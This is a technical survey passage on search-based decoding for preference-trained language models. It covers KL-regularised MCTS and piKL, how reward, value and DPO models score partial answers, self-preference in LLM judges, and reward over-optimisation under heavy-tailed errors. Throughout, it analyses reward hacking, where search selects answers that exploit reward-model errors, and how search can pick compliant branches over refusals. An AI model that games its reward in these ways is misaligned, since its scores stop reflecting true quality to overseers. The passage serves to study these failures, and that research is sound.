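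If a policy solved the RLHF objective exactly, subtracting the penalty β log(policy/reference) from the reward r would give the same result for every answer to a prompt, by the formula behind DPO. If later rewards were not discounted, all branches would then have equal values, and the search formula would return the prior unchanged. Any improvement from the search must therefore come from places where training fell short of the optimum. Omitting the penalty applies the reward a second time to a policy that already reflects it. Liu and colleagues warn that this increases the risk of reward hacking, where a model scores highly by exploiting errors in the reward. They still omitted the penalty in their experiment with a helpful and harmless chatbot, because they could not calculate it correctly given how they had trained that model. They also warn that their method could lead a model to write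 harmful text that ordinary decoding would not produce, especially if someone tampers with the value model.

Text poses another problem that board games do not, because many branches can mean the same thing. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) argues that ordinary visit counts treat related lines of reasoning as unrelated, so the program explores the same idea repeatedly. It replaces these counts with learned ones that related branches share. The problem could also affect refusals. If refusals are spread over several wordings, a single compliant branch can have the most visits even when the refusals together have more. A program that chooses the most-visited branch will then comply.

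### Holding search to human play with a fixed penalty

A search can also use a penalty that stays the same however long it runs. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) wanted programs that play well but still choose the moves people would. They began with ordinary MCTS in chess and Go, taking the prior and the values from networks trained on human games. With 50 simulations per move, they varied c and measured how often the program's top choice matched the move a person had made.

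| Setting | Chess, players rated 1900–1999 | Go, professionals |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| c = 10 | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| c = 5 | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| c = 2 | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 57.1% |

Moderate search improved both strength and the prediction of human moves. At some settings, the network with search won more than 90% of games against the same network without it. This is probably because strong players plan ahead, which a network trained only to imitate their moves does poorly. Search made prediction worse only when the prior had little weight. Accuracy fell most for the weakest chess players tested, from 51.1% to 47.4% at c = 0.5.

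For games with simultaneous moves, where ordinary MCTS does not work, Jacob and colleagues developed piKL. Each player repeatedly adjusts its policy π to maximise

expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ anchor)

The anchor is the policy that imitates humans, and λ stays fixed. If the values are also fixed, the result settles at anchor(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), rescaled to sum to one. This is the RLHF solution with λ in place of β. With λ = 0.1 and the priors and values from the earlier example, compliance would settle at about 17%, and further iterations would not change it.

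They tested piKL in no-press Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and conquest in which players cannot exchange messages. The program looked one turn ahead and considered up to 30 likely actions for each player. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better. Strength and human-likeness therefore conflicted only over part of the range.

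Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) replaced the single λ with a range of values in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, because some players stay closer to common habits than others. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of their agent averaged 27% and 26% of the points, where an equal split among seven players would give 14%. They ranked first and third by Elo rating, although the margins of error were wide. The agent modelled every player with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, but after the first turn it chose its own moves with λ = 0.0001. At that setting, an advantage of 0.001 in expected score multiplies the odds of a move by about 22,000. The penalty on the agent's own moves was therefore very weak, and the shortlist of 30 likely actions probably limited them more.

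### What carries over from games to text

The formula for a fixed penalty applies to any list of candidates, and a developer could use an RLHF-trained model as the anchor. The evidence that anchoring does little harm to performance is harder to transfer. Jacob and colleagues could measure success by wins, which did not depend on the scores used in the search. In open-ended text, a higher reward may only mean that the search has exploited the reward model. They also measured human-likeness by how well the program's choices matched human moves, which gives little information about actions that a policy takes once in a thousand times. They report that the direction of the KL divergence hardly mattered for their purposes, but in the two-action example it changed the share of the rare action from 3% to 17%.

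*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tests this directly on text, using a game between two players. The generator is told whether to give a correct or an incorrect answer and picks one from a fixed list. The discriminator guesses which kind it was told to give, and both earn a point if the guess is right. Without an anchor, the two could score perfectly while treating a false answer as correct, such as that Barack Obama was born in Nairobi. A piKL penalty with λ = 0.1 therefore keeps each player close to the language model's original judgements. The team tested this on LLaMA models, which had no preference training, using 200 multiple-choice questions about helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The 7-billion-parameter model chose the better answer 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.3% when it picked the answer it found most probable. For the 13-billion-parameter model,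 the same λ gave 61.1%, compared with 69.2% from using the discriminator's original judgements alone. Using different weights for the two players raised the score to 70.6%. A penalty that works for one model can therefore suppress useful information from the evaluator in another.

A fixed KL penalty also preserves the anchor's faults. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that if the anchor sometimes produces bad outputs, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty will too. Making those outputs any rarer would lower the policy's total score, which is its reward minus the penalty.

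In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) identify a deeper problem with anchors that imitate people. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator cannot reliably predict what a person would do, so it must give some probability to actions that no person would take. An optimiser can then amplify those actions with only a modest increase in KL divergence. For an idealised imitator, they prove that the KL divergence needed to reach nearly maximal reward after some unprecedented event depends on how simply one can describe the event and the reward. More human data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which happens extremely slowly. Their proof concerns reinforcement learning rather than search, but piKL uses the same kind of penalty. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with such a penalty, using Mixtral-8x7B as the anchor,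 and saw a milder form of the predicted failure, which they call bad but not catastrophic. Diplomacy largely avoids this problem because the rules define every legal order. An open-ended conversation can much more easily move outside the situations the anchor learned from.

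## How reward models, value models and the policy itself score unfinished answers

In the refusal example, the values 0.5 and 0.8 were given. A real search program has to compute such values from a prefix, an unfinished answer that may be only a few words long.

### What a good score would measure

According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), if a program keeps one prefix and has a policy complete it once, the ideal score for that prefix is the average quality of the completions the policy would write. A value model estimates this average.

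A search that goes on choosing needs a different score, as an example from Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, makes clear. After opening A, a model writes an answer worth 6 or an answer worth −6 with equal probability. After opening B, it always writes an answer worth 4. On average A is worth 0, so B looks better. But if the program samples n completions and keeps the best, A is worth 6 − 12/2^n, which is 3 for two completions and 4.5 for three. From three completions on, A is the better opening. Rashid and colleagues conclude that a prefix should get the score of its best possible completion, which is 6 for A. The RLHF objective leads to a value between the average and the maximum:

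V(prefix) = β × log(average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's completions)

With β = 1, this gives 5.3 for A. V moves toward the average as β increases and toward the maximum as β decreases. A has a higher V than B when β is below about 2.9.

The choice between average value and best-completion value affects safety when a reward model wrongly gives a harmful answer a high score. If the policy rarely continues an opening into that answer, the opening's average value stays low, but its best-completion value still rises to the full mistaken reward.

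*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* calls pruning a branch safe only if the pruning test never rejects a prefix that could still succeed, and learned scores generally don't guarantee this. Unlike MCTS, beam search cannot return to a branch that it scored badly at first. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs cases in which beam search fails even with the exact RLHF value, unless the number of beams grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

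### Reward models trained on finished answers

The cheapest design applies an ordinary reward model at every token. ARGS, a much-cited method of this kind, leaves the language model unchanged and ranks its likeliest next tokens by

log(reference probability of the token) + w × r(text so far plus the token)

where w sets the weight of the reward. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained on finished answers may assign any number at all to a prefix. Their argument treats the score of a finished answer as a sum of contributions, one from each token. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the total, and the same total can be divided among the tokens in endless ways. In the extreme case every token contributes zero except the last, which brings the whole reward. Such a model ranks finished answers perfectly,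 yet with token sampling ARGS would write exactly like the unguided language model until the final token.

The theorem describes all the prefix scores that the training loss allows, a wider range than trained networks will produce. A network scores a partial answer with the same weights it uses for a complete one, so its prefix scores are probably related to the text, but how closely has to be measured.

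In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot replies. They cut both replies in each pair to the same length and checked whether reward models still scored the preferred one higher. The models did so for 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, where guessing would give 50%. Part of this shortfall arises because the better reply does not always begin better. Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judge the fragments as stand-ins for people. These judges agreed with the reward models more than 65% of the time, but at 5 tokens they agreed with the label of the full reply less than 45% of the time. The reward models seem to score the fragment itself, much as a reader would, but a search needs scores that predict the quality of the finished reply.

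Reward models also differ in how much text they need. The gap between the two replies' scores widens as the fragments get longer. UltraRM, with 13 billion parameters, reached 63% of its maximum gap after 15 tokens, while the much smaller DeBERTa needed about 35 tokens to do comparably well.

A small test with people supports this. Rashid and colleagues asked two people which of two partial summaries looked more promising, and compared their choices with the scores of a reward model trained on full summaries. Agreement was 50%, 43% and 50% when the summaries stopped at a quarter, a half and three quarters of their length, and 80% for complete ones. These figures are very rough because there were only ten pairs at each length.

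*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) is more favourable to scoring partial answers. On 50 HH-RLHF prompts, the correlation between a DeBERTa reward model's partial and final scores rose steadily from block to block, and the paper takes this as a sign that partial rewards predict final ones well. Some of that rise is inevitable, since a prefix that contains nine tenths of an answer will score much like the full answer. Prediction is hardest in the early blocks, where a search makes its most consequential choices.

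The score of an unfinished answer also depends on where the program cuts the text. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025), which concerns models that describe images, notes that reward models also respond to how well-formed a text is. A better answer can therefore score lower because it was cut in the middle of a word. Scoring only at the ends of sentences should reduce this problem, but it leaves fewer chances to steer the output.

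When a reply should be a refusal, a reward model's scores are probably least useful in the first few tokens. The model can give a harmful reply a low score for its content, but the first five tokens contain almost none of it. A token-by-token search may therefore choose between refusing and complying with little guidance, and get low scores only after it has dropped the other openings. This is a conjecture, since the 57% is an average over many kinds of reply. Refusals could be easier to recognise early because they tend to start with stock phrases.

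Reward-guided search can still be useful when prefix scores are unreliable. Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025) report in *Reward-Guided Tree Search for Inference Time Alignment of Large Language Models* that their tree search, DARWIN, beat both best-of-n and ARGS on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, two standard tests of chatbot quality. It performed about as well on these tests as preference-trained models.

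### Training the scorer on prefixes

In 2024, Rashid and colleagues proposed a repair called PARGS, which trains the reward model on prefixes as well as full answers. PARGS assumes that if people preferred one answer to another, the first i tokens of the preferred answer also beat the first i tokens of the other, and it applies the Bradley-Terry loss at many lengths i. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores then determines the probability that an answer starting with the first prefix beats one starting with the second.

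The resulting text still does not follow the RLHF policy. Rashid and colleagues prove that each token's probability is proportional to the ratio of two RLHF policies, one for prefixes of length i and one for prefixes of length i − 1. Sampling from the single RLHF policy for whole answers would require summing over every possible continuation at every token, which is infeasible.

The benefit depended on the task. When GPT-2 Large summarised Reddit posts, PARGS earned an average reward of 2.36, against 1.57 for ARGS, 2.2 for best-of-10 and 2.41 for a model trained with PPO. When Llama-2-7B answered HH-RLHF prompts, PARGS scored −0.88 and ARGS −0.97, a difference well within chance. Best-of-10, which scores only complete replies, reached 0.17 on the same prompts. GPT-4 also preferred the best-of-10 replies, choosing PARGS in 36% of comparisons and calling 11% ties. Best-of-10 uses far more computation,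 but in dialogue, waiting to score the whole reply gave better results.

PARGS's score for an opening depends on which endings happen to be in the data, a flaw the same group described a year later. For example, if the best answer beats one rival, and that rival beats two poor answers that share the best answer's opening, the shared opening has won one comparison and lost two. PARGS therefore scores it below the rival's opening, even though only the shared opening leads to the best answer.

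The later method, FaRMA, aims directly at the best completion. Besides the usual training on finished answers, it pushes the score of each prefix towards the highest score among its one-token extensions:

V(prefix) = max over next tokens of V(prefix + token)

If this holds at every step, the score of a prefix equals the reward of its best completion. The network scores all possible next tokens at once, so decoding needs one call per token instead of one per candidate. On summaries by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, FaRMA matched PPO and got a reward of 2.05 in 5 minutes, compared with 1.56 in 31 minutes for PARGS. On dialogue, FaRMA got 1.80 and PARGS 1.63, a gap no larger than the standard error of either figure.

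FaRMA is also more vulnerable to reward errors because it takes a maximum over every possible next token, which includes continuations that no sensible policy would generate.

Xie and colleagues designed SP-PRM to address the problem that the labels prefixes inherit from full answers may be wrong. It cuts pairs of answers at random points, drops each pair on which a strong reward model disagrees with the inherited label, and gives more weight to the remaining pairs when that model is confident. They report gains of 3.6% to 10.3% over existing reward-guided methods in GPT-4's evaluations. Their results also suggest that average reward may be a poor measure of answer quality. When they used the new scorer for best-of-64 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, average reward fell from 3.26 to 3.04, but the share of replies that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unguided model's rose from 71.7%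 to 77.7%.

### The PPO value model

A PPO value model learns from the policy's unfinished answers, so its scores reflect both what the reward model scores highly and how the policy usually continues. An opening that complies with a harmful request can get a high value either because the reward model gives compliant answers high scores or because the policy usually goes on to refuse.

Liu and colleagues' study is still the main test of such a model in tree search. In the toxicity experiment, they trained GPT-2 Large using PPO, with rewards based on Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. For every prompt from RealToxicityPrompts, they then generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens with the PPO policy alone and 25 with MCTS, which ran 20 simulations per token. The highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over prompts, was 0.188 for the policy and 0.124 for MCTS. Human raters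 compared samples for 100 of the prompts and judged the MCTS text less toxic in 27% of cases and the policy's text less toxic in 19%.

Best-of-20 reached only 0.178, but the comparison makes tree search look better than it should, because Liu and colleagues had the value model choose among the finished candidates. They assumed that Perspective API would not be available when the model writes. Their experiment on steering text towards positive sentiment, with 50 candidates or simulations, shows how much this matters. Perplexity measures fluency using another language model, and lower is better.

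| Search method | Evaluator | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PPO policy alone) | None | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best-of-50 | Value model | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best-of-50 | Reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| One token at a time, no tree | Value model | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| MCTS | Reward model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| MCTS | Value model | 86.7% | 3.42 |

The value model was useless for choosing among finished texts but was the best guide for tree search. PPO trains it to forecast from a prefix, not to match the reward once the text is complete. The reward model was clearly better than the value model on finished texts but worse in the tree, even though the search aimed for the quality that the reward model measures. A system that needs both kinds of score should probably use both models. Search also compared well with more training. PPO needed nine times as many additional steps to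 reach a similar success rate, 86.3%, and its perplexity rose to 4.12.

The dialogue experiment comes closest to testing trained behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a chatbot from LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF data and initialised its value model from a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Under that reward model, the PPO policy's replies scored 1.718 on average and the MCTS replies scored 1.753. When the reward model replaced the value model inside the search, the average fell to 1.700, slightly below the PPO policy without search, even though the same model was used to guide the search and score the replies. Sampling each token according to the value model's scores, without a tree, produced replies that averaged 0.895.

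All but the last of these differences are small, and the human evaluation favoured MCTS by only 5 percentage points. The paper reports a single average over helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, so more helpful replies on some prompts could offset more harmful ones on others. The result therefore does little to show whether the authors' warning about harmful text is justified.

This was a 2023 study of small models, and its clearest successes came on texts of 20 tokens. Later work has examined more closely whether value models can rank continuations. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) cites a classical theorem as the basis for guiding a model step by step. If a value model predicts exactly how much reward the policy would earn after each possible action, then always taking the highest-valued action earns at least as much on average as following the policy. The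 guarantee covers only reward, and it depends on ranking the actions correctly.

PPO value models often rank unfinished answers wrongly in long reasoning. *VinePPO* (2024) sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a mathematical solution and checked whether the value model scored the best one highest. The value model performed near chance for most of training and improved only slightly. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated the true chance of success at several points in each solution by sampling many completions from each point, then checked whether the value model's score rose and fell with it. Between neighbouring points, the score moved in the right direction 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In one solution, the false claim that an equation has only one root cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the value model raised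 its estimate by almost 4.

Wang and colleagues derive how a value ought to move when the outcome is simply success or failure:

log-odds of success after the token − log-odds before it = log(P(token | success) / P(token | failure))

This is Bayes' rule, and it holds for any yes-or-no outcome, including harm. If 1% of the answers that continue from some point are harmful, and the next token is ten times as likely in harmful answers as in harmless ones, that token raises the risk to about 9%. A value model that guards against harm has to detect such jumps at single tokens, and the models in these tests did this badly. The proposed remedy is to have the network output the change in value at each token, then add up the changes. With the policy held fixed, this method got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard value model trained on the same loss.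 That is still close to guessing, although mathematics scores after full training rose by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two models.

Both studies used rewards for correct answers, and a preference reward may be easier or harder to predict. The failures also don't extend to all value models, and guiding a trained policy by value has worked better than reusing the value model left over from PPO. *ReST-RL* (2025) trains a value model separately, after the policy is fixed, so that the learning target doesn't shift. In coding tasks, MCTS with this value model scored higher than MCTS with a reward model in all four comparisons, for example 0.615 against 0.538. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that guidance from a value model improved a small reasoning model's accuracy more than majority voting did, even though the reasoning model had already been trained with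 PPO.

### Searching a DPO policy by its own probabilities

DPO leaves no value model behind, but Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that the policy's own probabilities contain one, provided that training reached the optimum. For the optimal policy, every token satisfies

β log(policy(token) / reference(token)) = reward for the token + V(text after it) − V(text before it)

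where V is the RLHF value defined above and both probabilities depend on the text so far. When these equations are added along an answer, every intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Only the two ends remain:

β log(policy(text) / reference(text)) = rewards along the way + V(end) − V(start)

A preference reward is given only for a complete answer, so for a prefix, the left-hand side equals the value of the prefix minus the value of the prompt alone.

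Moving the reference to the other side gives the result that matters for search:

rewards + V(end) + β log reference(text) = V(start) + β log policy(text)

V(start) is the same for every branch, so searching for text that has high value and is likely under the reference policy is the same as searching for text that is likely under the trained policy. Standard beam search on the trained policy's probabilities is therefore already guided by value and needs no separate evaluator.

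Of the evaluators considered here, the policy's own probability should be the least likely to find rare behaviour, because it favours what the policy would typically write. If a policy opens with a refusal 99% of the time, a search by probability should normally return a refusal too, unless the refusals are split among many wordings.

However, *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) points out that even the optimal policy can give the lower-reward answer a higher probability, because its probabilities also depend on the reference policy. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. If the worse answer is ten times as likely under the reference policy, it remains slightly more likely under the optimal policy. The paper's method therefore picks tokens by the ratio of their probability under the DPO model to their probability under the reference model it started from,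 which removes the reference model's influence. It considers only tokens that are sufficiently likely under the DPO model, since the ratio is unreliable for rare tokens and maximising it over all tokens produces degenerate text.

Length can also bias a search that ranks branches by their total log-ratio, β log(policy/reference). On text sampled from the reference policy, this total averages −β times a KL divergence, so it is negative and falls further with each token, and the search can drift towards short answers. On text sampled from the trained policy, the average is positive and grows with each token, so the search can drift towards long ones.

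Rafailov and colleagues tested search by probability on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model that they trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared its summaries of 256 posts with summaries people had preferred. Beam search with five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over decoding with a single beam, for models trained at three values of β. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer summaries. Rafailov and colleagues interpreted this as over-optimisation of the reward implicit in the policy. The lengthening is surprising because every extra token lowers the probability of a text, but many beam search programs divide the score by the length, which may have contributed.

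They also looked at the scores of individual tokens. In a summary of a post about a job offer, they changed a salary of 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level position to a management position. The DPO model's log ratios stood out at the false words and barely changed elsewhere. The model was trained only on choices between whole summaries, so this suggests that DPO can work out which words make a summary worse. However, the example was hand-picked and doesn't show how reliably DPO does this.

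The weakest part of this method is its assumption that the policy is optimal. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared DPO-style implicit reward models with ordinary ones that used the same data, loss and language model. The implicit models relied more on superficial token-level cues and often generalised worse, especially when the wording changed. In a search, such a model could give more weight to the stock phrases of a refusal or a polite answer than to the content that follows. TreeBoN, by Qiu and colleagues, prunes with this kind of score but limits its reliance on such cues by leaving the final choice to an ordinary reward model.

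### The policy as judge of its own branches

In Tree-of-Thoughts and similar methods, the policy scores its own branches by following a written instruction, usually without any training as a scorer. Preference training has shaped the policy's judgement, but the instruction determines which part of that judgement the search uses. A model told to rate how much a step contributes to solving the task may well rate a refusal as no progress, even if it would have refused if asked directly to do the task.

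Much of the recent research on such judges concerns self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output over that of other models. Researchers disagree about how strong this tendency is. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early tests counted a strong model as biased even when it correctly rated its own answers as better. Later tests corrected for this but still confused bias with uncertainty, because a judge that cannot identify the right answer makes errors that look like favouritism. The paper proposes a control group of matched outputs to separate the two.

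Judges usually favour their own model or model family more than unrelated judges do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured how much stronger this preference was in each judge than in human raters, then subtracted the corresponding figure for six unrelated judges. The difference was positive for most pairs and criteria across seven languages. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that two reasoning models also rated their own answers too highly and were not always less biased than a conventional chat model. All three were built on Qwen2.5-32B.

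When a model scores a tree it wrote entirely itself, a bias towards its own text does little direct harm if it raises every branch's score equally, because the ranking stays the same. The bias becomes a problem when it raises some branches' scores more than others. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference in judges that checked answers against lists of criteria, using a ratio where values above 1 indicate bias. On a coding benchmark, the ratio reached 1.88 for answers that a judge recognised as its own. The bias also grew with answer length, both on this benchmark and on a set of health questions. Familiar wording did not fully explain the bias, since the ratio on the coding benchmark was still 1.48 among the texts that the judge found most predictable. If the same holds in tree search, a model that grades its own branches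 will favour longer ones and those most typical of its style. Branches that contain other text, such as a quoted document or another model's suggestion, would be at a disadvantage.

A more basic difficulty is that the same model writes and grades the branches, so the same mistakes can affect both. A model that has learned a false statement may write it into a branch and then grade the branch as sound. Sampling more branches does not help if all of them contain the same error, and selection makes matters worse if the model grades the few correct branches as wrong. A search also needs calibrated grades, meaning that branches graded as 80% likely to succeed should succeed about 80% of the time. The studies of self-preference compare finished answers, so they do not directly measure calibration on unfinished ones.

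Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, train the policy to score its own unfinished answers. They add a second channel to the network, which predicts the final reward at every token while the first channel generates text. The program extends each prefix in k ways to a depth of d, gives each node the value of its best descendant and takes the step with the highest value. The final replies won 79.7% of comparisons with greedy decoding when the policy was left unchanged, and 89.4% when it also had DPO training. Because one network both writes and scores, the search is fast enough for live use. With k = 4 and d = 3, which gives 64 branches, it takes in theory about three times as long per token as greedy decoding. The method needs no grading instruction, but its predictions still inherit any errors in the reward it learned from.

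## How search exploits errors in the reward

Every evaluator makes errors, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate selects for errors that raise the score as well as for quality. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an expected score of 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Its expected true quality is only half of that, about 1.77, and the other half is error.

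The half follows from a rule in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). When quality and error are independent and normally distributed, selection divides the gain in score between them in proportion to their variances. If the error had three times the variance of quality, the winner would score about 5.02 but have a quality of only 1.25, so a developer who judged the search by its scores would greatly overestimate the quality of its results. Quality still rises as n grows, so errors of this kind waste some of the search but don't make it harmful.

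### Errors with heavy tails

That reassuring result depends on how often very large errors occur. If quality is standard normal and the error is independent of it, then whatever distribution the error has, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

−d/ds log f(s)

where f is the probability density of the scores. In words, expected quality equals the rate at which scores become rarer around s. With normal errors this gives s/2, as above. If the density of large errors falls off exponentially, the rate is constant and quality levels off, however high the score. If the density falls off as s^−4, quality is about 4/s, which is 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.04 at a score of 100. With errors like these, an extreme score almost always comes from one huge error, so the very highest-scoring answers are close to average.

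Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose the error is independent of quality. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with quality's, the average quality of accepted answers returns to its level without selection as the minimum accepted score rises. If the error's tail thins faster than every exponential, average quality instead rises without limit, provided that quality has no ceiling.

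They also show that a KL penalty gives little protection against heavy tails. Suppose the reference policy's answers score above t with probability t^−3, so that only one in a trillion scores above 10,000. Another policy could give such answers with probability 0.001 and otherwise behave like the reference. Its average reward would be higher by at least 10, but the KL divergence would be just 0.02, because it is an average and the policy behaves like the reference 99.9% of the time.

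Best-of-100 could raise the probability of those answers to at most one in 10 billion. Once an error is large enough to make an answer win, its size doesn't matter, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. MCTS is more vulnerable to large errors because it averages scores. If 49 visits to a branch return 0 and one returns a mistaken 100, the branch's value becomes 2. A PRM that outputs a probability between 0 and 1 cannot make errors that large.

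Existing reward models may rarely give extremely high scores by mistake. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also ran an automated attack to find token sequences with high scores. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These tests cannot rule out rarer errors, since an error that occurs once in a million answers would probably not appear in 16,000 samples.

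### Errors that favour bad answers

Even light-tailed errors can make quality fall if they depend on quality. Suppose a scorer scores 99% of answers accurately, and the quality of those answers is standard normal. The other 1% have a quality of −3, but the scorer gives them a 5. The table compares this case with the independent normal errors from the opening example.

| Answers sampled | Score, independent errors | Quality, independent errors | Score, 1% overrated | Quality, 1% overrated |
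|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.87 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.09 | −0.98 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.00 | −3.00 |

With ten samples, the two scorers select answers of almost the same quality, and the flawed one seems more trustworthy because its scores are lower. By 100 samples, the search usually returns an answer that the flawed scorer overrates. The score rises throughout, so monitoring it would not reveal the problem.

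This can happen even with an unbiased scorer. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is again standard normal, and the scorer rates unusually good and unusually bad answers exactly. For ordinary answers, within one standard deviation of the average, it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of about 0.87, and one that scores 4 has only about 0.29, because ordinary answers with large positive errors far outnumber answers whose quality is actually 4. Kwa and colleagues state that quality tends to 0 as selection strengthens. The limit is actually 1, because the better ordinary answers need a smaller error to reach a given score, but the example still shows that an unbiased scorer with light-tailed errors can stop rewarding quality.

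### The gold-reward experiments

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this decline. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs to serve as imperfect proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

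Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted one curve for each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Since this divergence grows only with log n, the curve declines slowly as n increases. If the peak is at n = 128, the curve does not return to its starting level until n is about 14 million. The team chose the formula for the curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They calculated the divergence with the formula that Beirami and colleagues later proved to be only an upper bound.

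Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to reach the same gold score, and its score also began to decline at a higher KL. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how hard two methods optimise. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, though they thought this might depend on their settings.

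They think α reflects the loss from independent errors, as in the opening example. This loss slows the gain without reversing it. They attribute β mainly to the proxy's failures on text unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length when extra length no longer helps. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores took longer to fall. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

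The set-up cannot reveal errors that the gold model shares with its proxies, or mistakes by human labellers. It also scored only finished answers. Gao and colleagues listed beam search among the methods still to study.

### What later work changed

The same kind of decline occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The curve fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data do not show which formula is correct. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

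Kwa and colleagues suspect that the original result occurred because the reward model's errors depend on answer quality. Independent light-tailed errors should not cause a decline, and the reward models they examined had light tails. Optimising for a high error may activate features of the reward model that are associated with bad answers. They also say that OpenAI's reward models could have had heavier tails than the open ones.

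Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean rule. Their model treats alignment as choosing among answers whose true rewards are independent normal variables, with comparisons as the only information. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

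Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The part with M arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. The best of 2M normal draws lies at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average, so no scoring method can achieve a larger gain.

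In the experiments, proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from M comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. Each proxy was then used for best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and the highest true reward at any n was recorded. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains open. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises it by only 40%.

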